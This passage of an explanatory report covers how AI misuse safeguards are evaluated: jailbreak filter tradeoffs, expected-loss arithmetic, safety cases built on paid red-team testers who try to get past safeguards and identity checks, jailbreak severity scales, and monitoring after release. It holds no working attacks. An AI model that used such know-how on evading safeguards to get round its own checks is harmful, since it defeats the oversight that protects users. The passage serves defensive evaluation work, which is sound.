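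Another method is to fix one measure and compare the other. This works well for filters, because a developer can adjust a filter's blocking threshold. Suppose A and B from the earlier example are both filters, and A looks safer only because its developer chose a stricter threshold. The tester could relax A's threshold until its utility matched B's 0.90. If A's security was then 0.85, it would be better than B at that level of utility, and if it was 0.75, it would be worse.

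Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds similarly. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping added refusals within limits on three tests of mostly harmless prompts. For longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the limit was 0.5 percentage points. A deployer can set such a limit according to how many refusals their customers will tolerate, then choose the filter that stops the most attacks within it.

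The fixed measure has to reflect the deployer's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the last-generation system and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's real traffic, the last-generation system refused 0.073% and the single classifier refused 0.038%, an almost twofold difference.

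## How do test results become a decision to deploy?

A limit on refusals lets a deployer pick the filter that stops the most attacks, but somebody still has to choose the limit. One way is to estimate what each kind of error costs and add the costs together:

expected loss = (hostile requests × share that succeed × cost of one success) + (harmless requests × share refused × cost of one refusal)

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. Defence A lets through 5% of attacks and refuses 1% of harmless requests, while Defence B lets through 10% of attacks and refuses 0.1% of harmless requests.

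| | Successful attacks a month | Harmless requests refused a month |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 50 | 99,990 |
| Defence B | 100 | 9,999 |

A stops 50 more attacks than B but refuses 89,991 more harmless requests. A is better only if one successful attack does more harm than about 1,800 wrongful refusals (89,991/50). If each refusal costs the company 50 cents in lost business, a successful attack would have to cost more than about $900 to justify choosing A. An attack that wins a $200 refund costs far less than that, but one that exposes a customer's medical records probably costs more.

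The same calculation shows whether a defence is worth deploying at all. If 80% of attacks would succeed without one, B stops 700 attacks a month but causes 9,999 refusals, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a refusal. Any extra computation the defence needs also adds to the loss.

It can also show that neither defence is good enough. If a successful attack costs $2,000 and a refusal 50 cents, the expected loss is about $150,000 a month with A and $205,000 with B. A service that would otherwise earn $100,000 a month shouldn't launch with either.

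### Inputs that no benchmark supplies

A benchmark can estimate the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless requests refused. The deployer has to get the other inputs elsewhere, and they can easily reverse the decision. This table changes only the number of hostile requests in the example:

| Hostile requests a month | A is better if one success costs more than |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18,000 refusals |
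| 1,000 | 1,800 refusals |
| 10,000 | 180 refusals |

Attacks are hard to count because they are rare. If 1,000 of 10 million monthly requests are hostile, a random sample of 10,000 contains one hostile request on average. A reviewer who finds exactly one can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the monthly total is between about 25 and 5,600. Across that range, the dividing line between A and B falls from 72,000 refusals to about 320. Reviewing only suspicious requests would find more attacks but miss the ones that look innocent.

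Attackers also adapt. If they study A until 9% of their attacks get through, while B still lets through 10%, A stops only ten more attacks a month than B, and the dividing line rises to about 9,000 refusals. The number of attacks can also depend on the defence, since some attackers will give up on a service that is hard to break and others will seek out one that is easy.

The estimated harm from a successful attack should include only harm that the attacker couldn't have done anyway, for example with a freely downloadable model. A benchmark that counts each harmful reply as one success doesn't measure this additional harm.

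### When a single success could be catastrophic

Expected loss works well for frequent, modest harms such as fraudulent refunds, because the deployer can check the estimate against each month's accounts. The deployer can't check estimates for rare disasters this way.

Suppose each successful attack has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Defence A's 50 successes a month then have an expected cost of $500,000, but the actual cost is zero in nearly every month. The chance of ten years passing without a disaster is about 99.4%, and it would still be about 94% if the true risk per success were ten times higher. After ten years without a disaster, the deployer would therefore have almost no way to tell whether the expected loss was $500,000 a month or $5 million.

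A company's own accounts would understate this loss. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion bears at most a tenth of the damage, and other people bear the rest.

An average attack success rate can also hide failures that come all at once. One defence might let through 50 of 1,000 attacks every month. Another might stop every attack for 19 months, then let all 1,000 through in the twentieth, after someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Both average 5%. If an attacker needs hundreds of answers to complete a dangerous project, they are much more likely to get them under the second defence.

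For harms like these, a deployer can set a maximum acceptable risk and ask for an argument that the system stays below it.

### Stating what a safeguard has to do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time.
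3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders producing or checking some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute also recommends showing the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. None of the five steps requires a particular score.

The first step is difficult. The institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out malicious cyber attacks. Davies said in late 2025 that the institute's team had broken every model it tested, so no current model could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. To be testable, a requirement would have to specify the attacker and the amount of effort the safeguards should withstand, such as 200 hours of work by someone without specialist training.

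### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK defence standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, or, if it is, that other measures control the risk.

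*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a representative set of the harmful requests a malicious user would need to make. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester spends and grades every reply from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered after a given time.

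Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. The testers learn when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

To turn the delay into a risk, Clymer and colleagues use a formula that amounts to

risk per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

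An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep going. Suppose an attacker using an assistant without safeguards has a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If safeguards add 30 days of work to the same set of requests, the attacker reaches 10% only after 50 days, and some attackers will have given up by then.

In this invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success does $1 million of damage. Half the attackers stop after 20 days and the other half after 50.

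| | Chance of success after 20 days | After 50 days | Average | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 2.5% | $250,000 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 20% | 15% | $1,500,000 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% | $600,000 |

The assistant adds $1.25 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $350,000 with them. A developer with a limit of $500,000 may deploy only the guarded version. But if there are 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the guarded version adds $700,000 and exceeds the limit, even though its test results are the same.

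Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the attackers' chance of success without the assistant. Tests of the model's capabilities help them estimate how much an unguarded assistant would help attackers, and the safeguard test measures only how long the safeguards delay attackers. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than no model.

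The limit is also an average, so a developer worried about rare disasters needs an additional limit on the worst outcomes.

The safety case then has to support three main claims:

- The assistant can't raise this type of risk above the limit in any way other than the one the developer studied.
- With the safeguards and the developer's procedures in place, the risk through that route stays below the limit.
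- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Each claim depends on narrower ones. For example, the testers must be more skilled than the attackers and have at least the same resources. The developer supports this by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them well for successes, and not giving them shares in the company. It also avoids training the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the routine updates that real attackers would face. Other claims, including that the requests are representative, depend on expert judgement alone.

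This method suits slow attacks. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, an attacker may find them before the developer can react, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. They also warn that overly cautious estimates could burden companies unnecessarily. Their formula leaves out the drawbacks of refusals for ordinary users, so it can show that a system is safe enough without showing that its safeguards are worth those drawbacks.

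### Judging each version of a service separately

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, along with results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk. Companies would also report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and what the model can do once they have.

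Another recommendation is to judge the safeguards in each major version of a service, because a company may sell the same model with different protections. Suppose vetted scientists send 100,000 requests a month, of which one on average is hostile. Attacks are then a tenth as common as in the earlier example, so A is better than B only if an attack does more harm than about 18,000 refusals. The looser filter may therefore suit the scientists even if the public version needs the stricter one. But a hostile scientist might do far more damage with an answer than a novice could, which is one reason GovAI recommends extra oversight wherever a company relaxes its restrictions for trusted users.

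GovAI also wants companies to say in advance how they will strengthen their safeguards as a model becomes more useful for biological work. A safeguard may be good enough for a model that saves an expert an hour but not for one that replaces the expert.

None of the seven recommendations sets a pass mark, but GovAI outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine results on filters, access controls and monitoring into one grade, to help judge whether a service is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. Like other composite scores, the grade would depend on how the evaluator weighted the parts.

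### Rating the jailbreak instead of the defence

The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 rating system grades individual jailbreaks. Ferreira compares it with CVSS, the scale security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published that July, shows in more detail how such a rating can work.

Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

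- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to use?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The total determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets CJS-0 whatever the other answers are. Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

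Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding up jailbreak counts across levels would be misleading. If the factor were five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would matter as much as 25 at CJS-2.

A jailbreak's severity rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been rated severe then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A rating can also rise if someone publishes a secret technique.

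A deployer can use these ratings to estimate how much harm a successful jailbreak could do and to decide how urgently to respond. The ratings are less helpful for choosing between defences, because a system with no rated jailbreaks may be untested.

### How Anthropic explained its decision on Claude Fable 5

The need for an agreed scale became clear after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak with a narrow effect led the US government to shut off access within days. Quartz (2026) reported that when the government lifted its export controls on the model, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks.

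In the document that introduced its severity scale, Anthropic also explained what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters should block. It divides requests into four groups:

| Type of request | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Developing a working exploit for a software flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
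| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Harmless | Fixing a known flaw | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In terms of the expected-loss formula, it accepted more refusals in exchange for fewer successful attacks. The document doesn't give the number of either, so a customer can't check whether the margin is too wide.

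Anthropic counts only additional harm when deciding which software flaws Fable 5 should look for. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many other models can find, because defenders benefit and attackers gain little. It tries to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could reliably find. As other models improve, some blocked searches should become allowed, and a refusal rate measured in July will no longer reflect the intended policy.

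### Do company policies, laws or standards set a pass mark?

Most companies set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead of its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 AI developers and finds that nine include conditions for stopping a deployment. OpenAI's policy, for example, forbids releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The capability threshold determines when safeguards are necessary, but "sufficiently" doesn't specify how good they have to be.

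Policies from xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks than most other companies' policies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still criticises the leading companies' policies for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Companies find numerical thresholds hard to set, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

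The legal texts that METR quotes also concern capabilities. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. In both cases the company chooses the thresholds.

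Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals with attacks more directly. It requires high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring, to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't define an appropriate level in numbers, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

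The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A supplier should confirm which date applies to its product.

NIST AI 100-2, the US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, gives deployers a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, includes a part on formal methods, the proof techniques behind deterministic certificates. Neither document sets a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate. Deployers who follow the ISO method still have to choose which changes to the input the system should withstand.

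FAR.AI's Minimal Standard comes closer to a pass mark, but it is voluntary. The UK government's testers have avoided issuing pass-or-fail verdicts. techUK (2024) reported that the testers didn't intend their evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

### Testing after release

A deployer has to repeat the calculation after release, because the attack success rate can rise suddenly. Suppose a new jailbreak raises the success rate of attacks against Defence B from 10% to 60%. With 1,000 hostile requests a month, attackers get 500 extra successes if the fix takes a month and about 17 if it takes a day. A deployer should therefore consider a supplier's response time along with its test results.

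Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that has one month to bring a rising risk back under control. To see whether a month is fast enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because each attacker still needed time to finish the project. The developer would have less time if news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers, but the simulation assumes it doesn't.

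The developer also keeps testers at work throughout the deployment, lets them search the internet for new techniques, and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. It buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. A falling price would be a warning that the safeguards were getting easier to break.

Ordinary monitoring can miss successful attacks because a filter records only the attacks it catches. A drop in blocked attacks could therefore mean that attackers have left or that they have found a way through. A deployer can check by regularly sending known attacks through the live system. If about 30 of 300 test attacks normally succeed, the number will usually vary between 20 and 40 by chance, and a result of 50 means that something has probably changed. This check can reveal a faulty update but not an attack that nobody on the team knows about.

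Outside researchers can fill part of that gap if they have somewhere to send what they find. Gleave and his co-authors write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks. Even these companies may dispute how serious a finding is, and they set their own deadlines for fixing it. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. The US think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that government agencies meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead, and set up a central place to report new jailbreaks.

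Testing on a fixed schedule isn't enough on its own, because a new model version, a new tool, a different group of users or a newly published attack can each invalidate an earlier result. Older scores also become harder to compare with newer ones. Gray Swan, for example, keeps adding new attacks, so two models released months apart may not have faced equally strong attacks. Before replacing one defence with another, a deployer should run the current attacks against both.
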